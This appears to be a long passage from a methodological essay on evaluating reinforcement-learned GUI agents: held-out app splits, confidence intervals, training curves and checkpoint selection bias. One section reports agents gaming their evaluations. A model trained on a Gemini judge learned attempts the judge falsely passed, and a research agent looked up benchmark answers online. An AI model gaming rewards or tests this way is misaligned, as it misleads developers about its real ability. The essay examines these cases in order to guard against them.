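Tran and colleagues calculated an interval of 9.1 to 14.1 points for the paper's main result, the 11.4-point drop from original to new apps, by resampling individual combinations of agent, app and task. That interval doesn't account for chance in which apps the benchmark includes. If the average success rate varied between apps with a standard deviation of 15 points, having only 11 original apps and 41 new ones would alone give the drop a standard error of about 5 points. The drop might still be real, but it would be much less certain than the published interval suggests.

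With only five apps, the cluster bootstrap is unreliable. Five draws from five apps can produce only 126 different combinations. About a third of the artificial test sets leave out Broccoli, which supplies half the data, and a few contain only Broccoli. If the agent improved in all five apps, every artificial test set would show a gain, and the interval would exclude zero however small or noisy the gains were. Even with apps of equal size, the interval would typically be more than a third narrower than the one based on 2.78 standard errors.

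MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number of groups is always enough, and that unequal group sizes make the problem worse. In simulations they describe, one group held half the data, as Broccoli does, and tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time, even with 201 groups. They generally recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the sign of each group's deviations from the model's predictions, but five groups allow only 2⁵, or 32, patterns of signs.

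A simple sign test has the same limit. If training had no effect, there would be a 2/32 (6.25%) chance of all five apps changing in the same direction, so five apps can't reach the 5% threshold even if every one improves. Six apps can, at 3.1%, but only if all six change in the same direction.

### Rotating the held-out apps

Gu and colleagues used one fixed division of their 17 apps. A developer could get more evidence from the same apps by rotating which ones are held out. For example, they could divide the apps into five groups of three or four and train five agents, leaving out a different group each time. Every app would then serve as an unseen app exactly once. Sister apps would have to stay in the same group, and the developer would need to fix the groups before seeing any results.

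This would give 17 gains to compare instead of five. With V_app at 0.04 and equal weights, the part of the standard error due to the choice of apps would fall from 8.9 points to 4.9. Broccoli would no longer dominate the result, and the five training runs would give some idea of how much luck in training matters. But a developer couldn't fully separate the effects of app choice and training luck, because each app would be tested with only one of the agents.

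The main drawback is the computing time. The longest run in Gu and colleagues' study, with 2,000 updates, took about 480 GPU hours. The runs on unseen apps had 500 updates, so five of them might take about 600 GPU hours if the time rises in proportion to the number of updates. The 17 results would also not be fully independent, since any two of the five agents would share about ten training apps. And the average would describe the training method rather than any one agent. That suits a paper about a method, but a company that wants to release a particular agent still needs to test that agent.

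### Spending a fixed number of runs

Suppose a developer can afford 240 attempts per model. The variance formula shows what each way of dividing them would achieve, again with the rough values for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time:

| Apps | Templates per app | Runs per template | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 48 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 5.7 |
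| 20 | 12 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 4.1 |

For a fixed number of attempts, the best plan is to use as many apps as possible, then as many templates as possible, and to run each template once. Miller reaches a similar conclusion about adding questions versus repeating them. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and answering four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

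Adding an app usually takes more effort than adding an attempt, because someone has to install it, write code to set up and check each task, and confirm that a person can complete the tasks. If adding an app takes as much effort as C attempts, about √(C × (1 − r)/r) attempts per app gives the lowest variance for the same total effort. With r at 0.2 and C at 100, that is 20 attempts per app, ideally each on a different template. Even when apps take a lot of effort to add, there is little reason to make hundreds of attempts in each of a few.

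Repeated runs are useful when the apps and tasks are fixed and the question is whether training helped on those. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These run counts give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and account only for randomness between runs.

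By the same calculation, with 48 instances and V_run at 0.11, the true gain would have to be about 19 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the claim were limited to these five apps. To have the same chance of detecting a true gain of 8.3 points, each model would need about 250 attempts, or 16 seeds for each of the 16 templates. That could establish that the agent had improved on these tasks. To show an average gain of 8.3 points across apps in general, if the true gain varied from app to app with a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would need at least a dozen apps, and more once the noise within each app is included.

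## Reading success curves across checkpoints

Testing every saved checkpoint, instead of only the agent before and after training, shows when the agent improved and whether it was still improving at the end. But it is easy to read too much into the resulting curve, because every bend looks as if it must have a cause.

Papers on reinforcement learning often plot training success next to test success. Training success is the share of the agent's practice attempts that earned a reward. In the runs by Gu and colleagues, each training step uses only two tasks with eight attempts at each, so the training curve depends heavily on which tasks come up. It also covers tasks the agent may have practised already. To compare seen and unseen apps fairly, the plot also needs a curve of each checkpoint's success on a fixed set of fresh tasks in the training apps.

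### Four common shapes

When success rises in both seen and unseen apps, the agent has probably learned something that works outside its training apps, even if the gap between the curves widens. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, for example, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Ministral 3-8B, on some types of household chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and held out other, harder types. Success rose from 8.2% to 98.6% on the trained types and from zero to 34.4% on the held-out ones. The gap grew from 8 points to 64, so a reader who looked only at the gap could mistake this for severe overfitting and miss the improvement on held-out chores.

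When success rises in the seen apps but stays flat in the unseen ones, the cause may be overfitting, which is the usual diagnosis, or it may be a floor effect or a test too small to detect a modest gain. Repeated attempts can identify a floor effect. If the agent never completes a task in 16 tries, either before or after training, that task provides little evidence about transfer.

A curve for unseen apps that rises and then falls suggests that the agent first learned general skills and later replaced them with habits specific to the training apps. Such a shift is plausible late in a GRPO run. Once an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a task, all eight attempts in a group succeed 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and such a group provides no learning signal. The updates then come from a shrinking set of tasks.

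But random variation produces the same shape. If a developer tests 11 checkpoints of exactly equal ability, one of the first ten will score highest about ten times in 11. If the test has 48 instances and chance in the attempts alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, the highest score will exceed the final checkpoint's by seven or eight points on average. An apparent peak is more convincing if several neighbouring checkpoints also score high, and if the drop appears again when the developer retests the peak and final checkpoints with new task details.

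A dip followed by a recovery can mean that the agent gave up an old habit before a better one worked, or that some equipment failed. In *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent trained to answer research questions relied on a separate server to summarise web pages. The server was too slow, requests timed out, and performance dipped around iteration 30 before recovering by about iteration 33. Phone emulators can also fail when overloaded. Gu and colleagues observe that emulators on one machine compete for memory and processor time, which can make them freeze or crash, so the team ran each one in its own container. A checkpoint that scores badly for this reason should return to its normal score in a rerun.

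### The curves for AndroidWorld-Generalization

Gu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their three splits, using 500 steps and the same settings each time. They then repeated the experiment with PPO. The table shows the gains in success rate, in points, and what the GRPO gains amount to in task instances:

| New in the test | GRPO | PPO | GRPO gain in instances |
|---|---|---|---|
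| Instances | 21.8 | 17.1 | 51 of 234 |
| Templates | 15.7 | 15.7 | about 8.5 of 54 |
| Apps | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4 of 48 |

Training success kept rising in all three GRPO runs, but test success on unseen templates and unseen apps levelled off early. PPO showed the same general pattern, so it is probably not specific to GRPO.

The agent was still learning while the unseen-app curve stayed flat, but probably not the answers to individual training tasks. At two tasks per step, 500 steps cover 1,000 tasks, and the training set for this split has 905 instances, so the agent met each instance about once. Those instances come from only 62 templates, however. If the tasks came up evenly, the agent worked on each template about 16 times, with eight attempts each time. Much of that practice, such as creating an event in one particular calendar app, may be useless in a recipe app.

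The flat part of the curve is good evidence that progress in the unseen apps was much slower than progress in training, but it can't show that progress stopped. Each test instance accounts for 2.1 points, so the line would still look flat if the agent mastered one more instance every few hundred updates.

The success rate didn't collapse either. One possible reason is that Gu and colleagues' version of GRPO penalizes moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much of its earlier skill the agent can lose. Testing this would require a run without the penalty.

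The order of the three gains makes sense, because each split removes more of what the agent has practised. But random variation between attempts could easily produce the 7.4-point difference between templates and apps on its own. It is less likely to explain the 13.5-point difference between instances and apps.

### Why the 26.1-point gain is not comparable

The paper's abstract instead reports improvements of 26.1% on unseen instances, 15.7% on unseen templates and 8.3% on unseen apps. The 26.1% figure comes from a different experiment, in which success rose from 23.0% to 49.1%. Gu and colleagues ran that experiment for 2,000 steps, four times as long as the others, and used a curriculum that started with easy tasks, added medium ones and finally included all tasks. The figure for unseen instances that is comparable to the other two is 21.8%.

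The longer experiment also used a different test. To match earlier work on AndroidWorld, Gu and colleagues evaluated this agent on all 116 templates, including the 38 fixed ones they had left out of training. About a third of the templates in this test of "unseen instances" were therefore unseen themselves, and some belonged to the three apps that were entirely absent from training. Compared with the other gains, the 26.1-point gain probably looks larger because of the extra training and may look smaller because of the extra templates, but the two effects can't be separated using the total alone.

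The result also does not show that the curriculum helped. An agent trained without one reached 45.1%, four points lower, but the scores of the agent trained with the curriculum had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the three evaluation seeds.

### Rising reward and flat validation on OSWorld

Cao and colleagues found a larger contrast between training and validation on the desktop. They trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, with GRPO on 32 OSWorld tasks. The model read a text description of each screen's elements and replied with short programs that moved the mouse or typed. Reward on the training tasks improved steadily, but validation accuracy showed "little to no gain".

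This resembles the ARPO result, in which nearly all the improvement came on the trained tasks. Cao and colleagues also modelled their choice of tasks on ARPO's. With 32 tasks and eight in each training batch, the agent returned to the same task every four steps, so it could raise its reward by learning a particular solution to each one.

Cao and colleagues offer two explanations: the validation tasks are inherently difficult for Qwen3-8B, and what it learned generalises poorly beyond the training environments. If the model is too weak for the validation tasks, a stronger starting model would help, whereas more varied training tasks would be the better response to overfitting. How they selected tasks makes the first explanation hard to dismiss. They filtered OSWorld for training tasks of easy, medium and hard difficulty, so the agent probably had some chance on each. If they didn't filter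 the validation tasks in the same way, many of those may have been beyond the model from the start.

The flat line shows that training reward alone is a poor guide to how an agent will do on other tasks. It doesn't measure transfer to new software, because Cao and colleagues don't describe the validation tasks as coming from unseen apps.

### Learning the test harness

Test success can rise, even in unseen apps, without the agent getting better at using apps. This can happen when the agent learns the test harness, the software that sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and scores the result.

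This could have happened in the AndroidWorld-Generalization experiments. Some AndroidWorld tasks are questions, such as what is on the calendar on Friday at 10, and the agent has to reply through an "answer" action. The starting model's original prompt had no such action, so Gu and colleagues added it. Before training, the model scored zero on questions. It may have failed some of them because it didn't know how to find the information, but it would also fail if it found the right appointment and never used the new action. Once training has taught the model to use the action, it has a chance of answering questions correctly in every app.

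Gu and colleagues describe the five unseen templates that the agent failed before training and completed afterwards. Three involve operating an app to delete several recipes, mark a location on a map or record an expense. The other two are questions. The researchers attribute the success on these two to skills learned from related templates, such as finding the right date in the calendar. That may well be true, but the agent also had to learn to answer, which could explain part of the gain.

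The unseen-app result is more sensitive to performance on a single app. AndroidWorld's templates for the to-do app Tasks are questions, such as which items are due on a certain date, and this app supplies 12 of the 48 test instances. The starting model presumably scored zero on all 12. Four correct answers there would account for the entire 8.3-point gain. Gu and colleagues don't report the gain for each app, so the four extra successes may equally have come from other apps.

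A simple control is to plot questions and other tasks separately. Gu and colleagues do this for their long run on unseen instances, and doing the same for the unseen apps would resolve much of the uncertainty. Another option is to teach the starting model how to use the harness before measuring its baseline, for example by putting one or two worked examples from the training apps in its prompt.

Results from Ferraz and colleagues suggest that such examples can matter a great deal. They gave untrained Ministral 3-8B one recorded attempt at a different type of chore from the one it had to do. Success rose from 8.2% to 35.6% on the easier types, but only from zero to 5.5% on the harder ones. The researchers suggest that the examples helped with breaking tasks into steps as well as with the format of actions, so the gain doesn't measure harness learning alone. Still, the starting model's success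 with a couple of examples is a stricter baseline. If fine-tuning raises success well above it, learning the format is no longer a good explanation for the gain.

### Changes in the mix of tasks

A curriculum can change the training success curve even when the agent stays the same. Gu and colleagues' final agent completed 62.3% of easy tasks, 40.7% of medium ones and 22.8% of hard ones, or 49.1% overall. If that same agent had moved from practising easy tasks to practising the full set, its expected success rate would have dropped by 13 points. Conversely, if a training program drops tasks that the agent keeps failing, the average can rise simply because the hardest tasks are gone.

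As a control, evaluators can score every checkpoint on one fixed set of tasks and plot a separate line for each level of difficulty. The separate lines also show whether practice on easy tasks helps with harder ones. Gu and colleagues report that it did in their long training run, though they found no success on hard questions. The harness may again have contributed, since an agent that learns to use the answer action on easy questions can also use it on medium ones.

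### Lenient judges

Many apps don't store their data where a script can check it, so developers sometimes use a language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. To test the effect of using such a judge for the reward, Gu and colleagues trained two agents with identical settings on 553 easy task instances from 38 templates. One agent's rewards came from AndroidWorld's scripts, and the other's came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was given the task, the screenshots and the actions, but not the agent's own reasoning, which might have led it to mark a failed attempt as a success.

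When scripts scored both agents after 400 steps, the agent trained with scripts had improved by 26.2 points and the one trained with Gemini by 11.5. During training, Gemini counted more successes than the scripts did, and the gap grew from 10 points to 20. The second agent had evidently learned, in part, to produce attempts that Gemini would wrongly count as successes. A developer who had only Gemini's verdicts would have seen a healthy curve and no sign that the agent had improved less than half as much as it could have with scripts.

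The comparison uses only one training run per reward. The percentages match gains of 16 and 7 tasks on a test of 61 tasks, the same as the number of easy templates in AndroidWorld. Random variation between attempts would not usually produce a difference of nine tasks, but another pair of training runs might give a noticeably different gap.

Cao and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their research agent. They used a language model to check answers during training, then scored the agent on 500 difficult questions. When the same model graded those answers, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 18.8%, a gain of about six points. Under a stricter judge, it rose from 9.2% to between 10.2% and 11.0%, a gain of one to two points.

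A constant error rate in the judge shifts the whole success curve, which is fairly harmless. But if the judge's rate of false passes grows during training, the curve can rise even when the agent isn't improving. To control for this, a developer should score the checkpoints with a checker that played no part in training, ideally a script that inspects the app's data. Where no script is possible, people can review a sample of the attempts that the judge passed, from both early and late checkpoints.

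Agents with web access can also look up the answers. Cao and colleagues found that their agent retrieved solutions to a science test from public pages, which raised its score without the reasoning the test was meant to measure. They blocked several websites, including Hugging Face and GitHub. A GUI agent with a browser could find a public benchmark's answers the same way, and its success curve would rise as it got better at searching.

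### When validation loss rises but the agent improves

Supervised fine-tuning provides another curve, the validation loss. This is the average of −log *p* over held-out demonstrations, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each successive token the demonstrator wrote. It takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to run. The textbook sign of overfitting is a validation loss that starts to rise after falling, while the training loss continues to fall, and the textbook response is to stop training at that point.

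For agents, that response can have a serious downside. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using demonstrations from a much larger model. The researchers measured the loss on demonstrations for 818 held-out questions and, after every pass through the training data, had the agent answer 3,000 other questions on its own.

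In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the loss was lowest after the first pass. The agent's success rate was always highest after the third pass or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a success rate 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9. These gaps are slightly too large, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. In the run with the largest gap, the loss was lowest after the first pass, when the success rate was 45.4%. After the next six passes, it was 49.3%, 51.7%, 51.1%, 51.7%, 52.1% and 51.8%.

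One likely reason is that tasks have several correct routes, which also makes per-step accuracy a poor guide. Suppose the demonstrator opened a menu and the agent prefers an equally good shortcut. Early in training, the agent might give the menu a probability of 40%, for a loss of 0.92. As it grows more confident in the shortcut, it gives the menu only 5%, for a loss of 3.00. The loss on this step more than triples, but the agent completes the task either way.

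Ferraz and colleagues saw the same mismatch over much longer training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for up to 50 passes on two text simulations, ALFWorld (chores) and ScienceWorld (science exercises), and tested checkpoints every five passes. Success rates often kept rising after validation loss had started to increase. This happened both on new tasks of the trained types and on task types absent from training. On the untrained types, the best results in several settings came near the end of the 50 passes. For their main experiments, they ignored the loss and fixed the training length in advance at 10 passes for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld.

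Neither study involves screens, clicking or unseen apps, so neither can show how long to train a GUI agent. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of interface, and most GUI tasks can be completed in more than one way. A rising validation loss is therefore a reason to test the later checkpoints on live tasks, but not enough reason to discard them.

### Looking for a late decline

Longer training can lower an agent's success even while its training score rises, and scores from only the start and end of training can't reveal such a fall. For example, in *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Qwen3.5-9B, to repair bugs in machine-learning code and reported that its success on general software problems rose from 24% to 33%. That is a useful gain on a kind of task it hadn't trained on, but from these two scores alone, the model could have been still improving when training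 ended, or it could have peaked at, say, 38% and been getting worse.

Even with a score for every checkpoint, it can be unclear whether a drop is real. The search-agent experiments in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* include 48 training runs with a score after every pass. The largest fall from a run's best score to its last was 2.0 points, from 54.2% after the fourth pass to 52.2% after the seventh. That is 60 questions out of 3,000, and the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap. Since this was the most extreme of 48 runs, the fall is probably mostly noise.

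On a 48-instance test of unseen apps, a fall of the same size would mean one fewer task completed. A late decline on that test would be more convincing if it appeared at about the same point in several training runs.

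## Choosing a checkpoint without using the test apps

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a paper usually reports the score of one. If the developer picks the checkpoint that did best on the test apps, its score will be too high on average, even if every evaluation ran correctly, because the highest of several noisy scores usually benefited from luck. This selection bias can be as large as the gains that papers report on unseen apps.

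### The formula for selection bias

Suppose a developer tests K checkpoints that all have the same true success rate, p, on the test apps. The measured score of checkpoint k is

score_k = p + s + e_k

where s is an error that affects every checkpoint equally and e_k is an error specific to checkpoint k. If σ is the standard deviation of a score's total error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, then s has variance ρσ² and e_k has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

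The shared error moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which one is highest, and it averages zero. The bias comes entirely from the largest e_k. If the errors follow a bell curve, its expected size is

selection bias = σ × m_K × √(1 − ρ)

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20, so most of the damage is done by the first few checkpoints.

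On a test with 48 instances, a score near 30% has a standard error of 6.6 points if every attempt is independent. If ten checkpoints have independent errors, their highest score will be about 10 points too high (6.6 × 1.54). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will be about 7 points too high. So an agent that learned nothing useful for the test apps would appear to score 7 to 10 points higher than a starting model that the developer tested only once.

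### Which errors the checkpoints share

All checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, so they share any luck in which apps and templates were chosen and which details filled the templates. If the test happens to contain easy recipes, every checkpoint benefits. A faulty checker or a tight step limit also affects them all, though perhaps not equally. The randomness of individual attempts, such as which action the model samples or how long a page takes to load, is not shared between checkpoints.

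A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for this test because differences between apps and tasks, which all checkpoints share, make up about half of the total variance in the rough figures used earlier (0.10 of 0.21). Calculating from the attempts alone gives nearly the same answer, 7.4 points, which is their standard deviation of 4.8 points times 1.54.

Uncertainty about which apps a developer happened to hold out raises the standard error of a score to about 14 points, but it doesn't increase the selection bias, because all the checkpoints share that error. Readers therefore can't tell from a wide interval around a single score how much picking the best checkpoint inflates its score.

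The estimate of 7 points may still be too low for a claim about new apps in general. One checkpoint may really be better than its neighbours in Broccoli but no better in other apps. Choosing it for its Broccoli score also selects on luck, and new seeds won't reveal this because the checkpoint's advantage in Broccoli is real.

The bias is largest when the curve is flat. If one checkpoint is far better than the others, it will usually score highest, and the bias will be small. But the unseen-app curves in AndroidWorld-Generalization levelled off early, which leaves many checkpoints of similar ability to choose from.

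Larger tests reduce the problem. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compared checkpoints on 3,000 questions, where each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With ten equally good checkpoints and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the bias would be about 1 point.

The number of checkpoints also matters when comparing methods. With 4.8 points of unshared noise, picking the best of 20 equally good checkpoints inflates the score by about 9.0 points, and picking the best of five inflates it by about 5.6. A method with 20 saved checkpoints would therefore lead an equally good method with five by more than 3 points.

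### Why testing after training is not enough

Gu and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and ran them on the test set only after training had finished. They say this prevents any leakage between training and test. It does keep test results from affecting the training run, since the software can't learn from them and the researchers can't stop the run or change the learning rate when the test curve starts to fall.

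Waiting until training ends to score checkpoints on the test apps doesn't prevent selection. Researchers can still report the highest point on the test curve, and the bias is the same as if they had scored the checkpoints during training. They can also use the curve to plan another run with different settings, which makes the test apps part of the development process. The only protection is to choose the checkpoint before seeing any test scores.

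The paper doesn't state which checkpoint its reported gains come from. They most likely come from the last one, since all three runs on the different splits lasted 500 steps and a follow-up experiment starts from the model trained for 500 steps. In that case, the 8.3-point gain on unseen apps has no selection bias from the choice of checkpoint. But if it were the highest of ten scores, about 7 of those points would be expected even from a flat curve.

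When a paper publishes a curve without a rule for choosing a checkpoint, the last point is the safest number to use. If the curve is flat near the end, the average of the last few points is a good alternative because it is less noisy.

### Five selection rules

The table compares the usual rules for choosing among a run's ten saved checkpoints. The attempt counts assume a split like the one for unseen apps in AndroidWorld-Generalization, with 62 training templates and three new seeds for each. The three validation apps are taken from the 12 training apps and have about 15 templates in total.

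| Rule | Bias in the test-app score | Attempts needed to choose | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | none, if the length was fixed beforehand | 0 | the agent got worse late in training |
| Step fixed in advance | none | 0, unless a pilot run sets the step | the step suits some methods better than others |
| Best on new instances of seen apps | none | 1,860 | success in seen apps may not track success elsewhere |
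| Best on validation apps | none | about 450 | a few apps give a noisy ranking, and training loses them |
| Best on test apps | about 7 points if the curve is flat | 480 | the test apps are no longer held out |

"None" refers only to selection bias. A test on five apps is still uncertain for all the other reasons. The first four rules can choose a poor checkpoint, but the reported score is still an unbiased estimate of how that checkpoint performs.

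Running the attempts takes less time than it might seem. Gu and colleagues wait at least 3 seconds after each action, and their training tasks average 15 steps. With 16 emulators in parallel, the waiting time for 1,860 attempts comes to about an hour and a half. The model's computing time adds to this, but for comparison, a 500-step training run probably takes around 120 GPU hours.

### The last checkpoint, or a fixed step

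Using the last checkpoint takes no extra work and prevents developers from picking a checkpoint because it looks good, if they decided how long to train before seeing any test results. A developer who extends a run because the test curve is rising, or stops it early because the curve has dipped, has used the test apps to choose the checkpoint, even if the paper calls it "final".

However, the rule depends heavily on the last stretch of training, so a late collapse in performance would make a useful method look useless. A common compromise is to evaluate every method at the same training step, which keeps the amount of training equal. But methods can peak at different steps, and then the choice of step determines which one scores highest.

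In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, for example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images by calling tools such as web search. They fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 6,196 demonstrations edited in different ways. Pruning removes steps whose results the demonstrator never used. Merging goes further and combines parallel steps into one, and a language model then rewrites the reasoning. Strict merging combines steps only if they feed the same later step, a condition that relaxed merging drops.

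They tested four checkpoints of each of these three agents on four sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Training step | Pruning | Strict merging | Relaxed merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 46.6 |
| 600 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| 800 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 47.2 |
| 1,396 (end) | 45.1 | 48.1 | 47.6 |

Pruning is the best of the three methods by more than 2 points at step 600, but the worst by more than 2 points at the end of training. Fixing either step in advance would have avoided selection bias, but step 600 would have led to a recommendation for pruning and the final step to a recommendation for a different method. Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss would also have favoured pruning, because the loss was lowest at step 600 for all three methods, but validation loss is an unreliable guide for agents.

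Chen and colleagues instead chose the best checkpoint for each method. This avoids favouring methods that learn at a particular speed, but they chose the checkpoints using the same four benchmarks they report. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning, the main baseline, only at step 600. The headline advantage of pruning over ordinary fine-tuning, 50.0% against 48.4%, is therefore the difference between the best of four scores and a single score.

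The benchmarks contain 1,101 questions, so each average has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. For four equally good checkpoints, m_K is 1.03, so the bias would be about 1.4 points if their errors were independent and 1.0 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The advantage is 1.7 points before rounding, so selection could account for most of it.

The pruned agent probably did get worse, since its fall of 4.9 points is larger than noise would usually produce. The strictly merged agent gained only 0.4 points between step 600 and the end, far less than the noise in either score. It could just as well have stayed flat, though Chen and colleagues describe a steady climb. The missing baseline scores matter more. If the score for ordinary fine-tuning also fell after step 600, the pruned agent might still be ahead at the end, but if that score kept rising, the pruned agent's advantage could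 have disappeared.

A fairer comparison would evaluate each method at its own best training step, chosen from the same number of checkpoints using data separate from the test apps. The developer could also report results at a step common to all methods, to show whether the ranking depends on how the checkpoint is chosen.

### Choosing on familiar apps

The developer can also test every checkpoint on new instances of the training tasks, choose the best, and only then run it on the test apps. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) states such a rule precisely for agents that operate websites by reading the page as text. It distinguishes held-out goals, which are training tasks with new details, from held-out tasks, which are absent from training.

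They first smooth the curve for held-out goals by averaging each score with its neighbours, using a window of three checkpoints. They then pick the checkpoint with the highest smoothed score and report its unsmoothed scores for both held-out goals and held-out tasks.

Smoothing makes a single lucky evaluation less likely to determine which checkpoint is chosen. If the errors specific to each checkpoint are independent, an average of three has a standard deviation √3 times smaller. For the flat curve, this would reduce the selection bias from about 7 points to about 4. Reporting the chosen checkpoint's unsmoothed score doesn't remove the remaining bias, because that score is part of the average used to select it. Smoothing also hides real peaks in the agent's performance if they are short.

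Vattikonda and colleagues used the score on held-out goals both to choose the checkpoint and to report results, so any remaining bias affects that score. They did not use the score on held-out tasks to choose the checkpoint. On MiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 12.0 points on held-out goals and 6.6 on held-out tasks. On WorkArena, a harder set of tasks in business software, the gains were 7.0 and 2.4 points. Selection probably explains little of the difference between the gains on goals and tasks, because the same rule was applied to both agents and most of the bias cancels. The simpler explanation is that the agent had practised the tasks from which the held-out goals were drawn.

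Developers can select training runs as well as checkpoints. In the same paper, Vattikonda and colleagues trained 1,370 configurations and reported runs chosen from that search. In one comparison of how much compute the methods used, they averaged the best two of ten reinforcement learning runs because their supervised run was in the top tenth of its group. This is a reasonable match, since the best two of ten draws from a normal distribution average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the 90th percentile is 1.28 above it. The matching makes the comparison fairer, but a developer who trains only once should expect a lower score than those reported.

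*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* uses separate data to select checkpoints and to report results. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers saved 16 checkpoints in each of 15 training runs and had every checkpoint play 96 development games eight times. They then tested only the checkpoint with the best development score from each run, using 134 other games set in households absent from training. Selection therefore biases the development scores but not the reported test results.

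That design takes 12,288 attempts per run to choose a checkpoint, and the chosen checkpoints still ranged from the fifth to the eighth pass through the data. In the paper's search experiments, neighbouring checkpoints often differed by less than their confidence intervals. The researchers call reliable selection on a small budget an open question.

The main doubt about using this rule for a GUI agent is whether success in familiar apps predicts success in unfamiliar ones. If success on new instances of the training tasks keeps rising, as training success did in AndroidWorld-Generalization, the rule will tend to pick a checkpoint near the end of training. That is harmless if success in unseen apps is flat, but if it has started to fall, the rule will miss the peak.

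### Choosing on validation apps

Validation apps address that doubt because the agent hasn't trained on them. But setting aside three of 12 training apps leaves the agent with a quarter fewer to learn from, which could reduce transfer by more than better checkpoint selection improves it.

Noise is a less obvious problem. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true success rates on the test apps have a standard deviation of 3 points. Picking the checkpoint with the highest true rate would then gain about 4.6 points over picking at random. But validation scores based on 45 attempts have about 4.9 points of unshared noise. Even if the checkpoints had the same true ranking on the validation apps as on the test apps, choosing by those scores would gain only about 2.4 points.

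New instances of the 62 training templates give 186 attempts per checkpoint, with only about 2.4 points of noise. If the checkpoints' true ranking were also the same on the seen apps as on the test apps, choosing on the seen apps would gain about 3.6 points. Validation apps are therefore the better choice only if they predict success on the test apps well enough to make up for their extra noise. With these numbers, success on the seen apps would have to correlate with success on the test apps less than two-thirds as strongly as success on the validation apps does.

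Running more seeds in the validation apps reduces this disadvantage, and 12 seeds instead of three would bring the noise down to the same level. But there would still be only three apps. If success in them depends on a skill that the test apps don't need, running more seeds will make choosing the wrong checkpoint more likely.

### What image recognition found

Researchers in image recognition faced the same choice in domain generalisation, where a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to recognise objects in sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for selecting the model.

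Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules on seven datasets. The first used images held back from the training domains, which corresponds to new instances of seen apps. The second held out each training domain in turn, much like rotating validation apps. The third used images from the test domain itself. They treated this third rule as an oracle, a reference point that no real developer would have, and let it evaluate only the final checkpoint, once, for each combination of settings. They recommended that researchers who use an oracle say so and state how often they consulted it.

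When every method received the same careful tuning, ordinary training on all the domains together did about as well as the specialised methods. This suggests that some of the earlier progress came from differences in tuning and selection.

Their comparison also gives a reason for caution about validation apps. Holding back images from the training domains generally worked better than holding out whole domains, even though holding out whole domains is closer to the test. The datasets had only three to six domains, so leaving one out removed much of the variety from training, and the ranking depended on very few domains. A developer with 12 training apps is somewhat better off, but only slightly if a few large apps supply most of the tasks.

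Later papers proposed averaging a model's weights over training instead of picking a single checkpoint. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on an unfamiliar domain fluctuates strongly even within one training run, which makes validation accuracy on familiar images a poor way to decide when to stop. Averaging the weights raised accuracy on the unfamiliar domain and made it agree better with validation accuracy. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages weights over a stretch of training chosen using validation loss.

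Averaging many checkpoints is appealing for GUI agents because the result depends less on which checkpoint happened to score well. But these experiments used image classifiers, and an agent has to choose a whole series of actions correctly. A developer would have to test the averaged model on the validation apps like any other candidate.

Agent developers sometimes also choose a checkpoint by testing on data unlike the training data. In *Paritok-4B*, Shi and Chen (2026) did this for a small model that shortens the files and command output sent to coding agents. The checkpoint they released did best on those tests but did not have the lowest training loss. As with validation apps, the published scores are unbiased only if they come from data that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

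### A worked procedure

Suppose a developer has 17 apps and assigns nine to training, three to validation and five to testing. The training run lasts 500 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of ten. The counts below are invented.

1. **Write down the plan.** Before training starts, the developer fixes the length of the run, the spacing of checkpoints, the seeds and a rule for ties. One possible tie rule is to take the earlier checkpoint if two scores differ by less than one standard error of the difference, since it has had less time to overfit.
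2. **Shortlist on the validation apps.** Each checkpoint attempts the 15 validation templates with three seeds, for a total of 450 attempts. The three best go on the shortlist.
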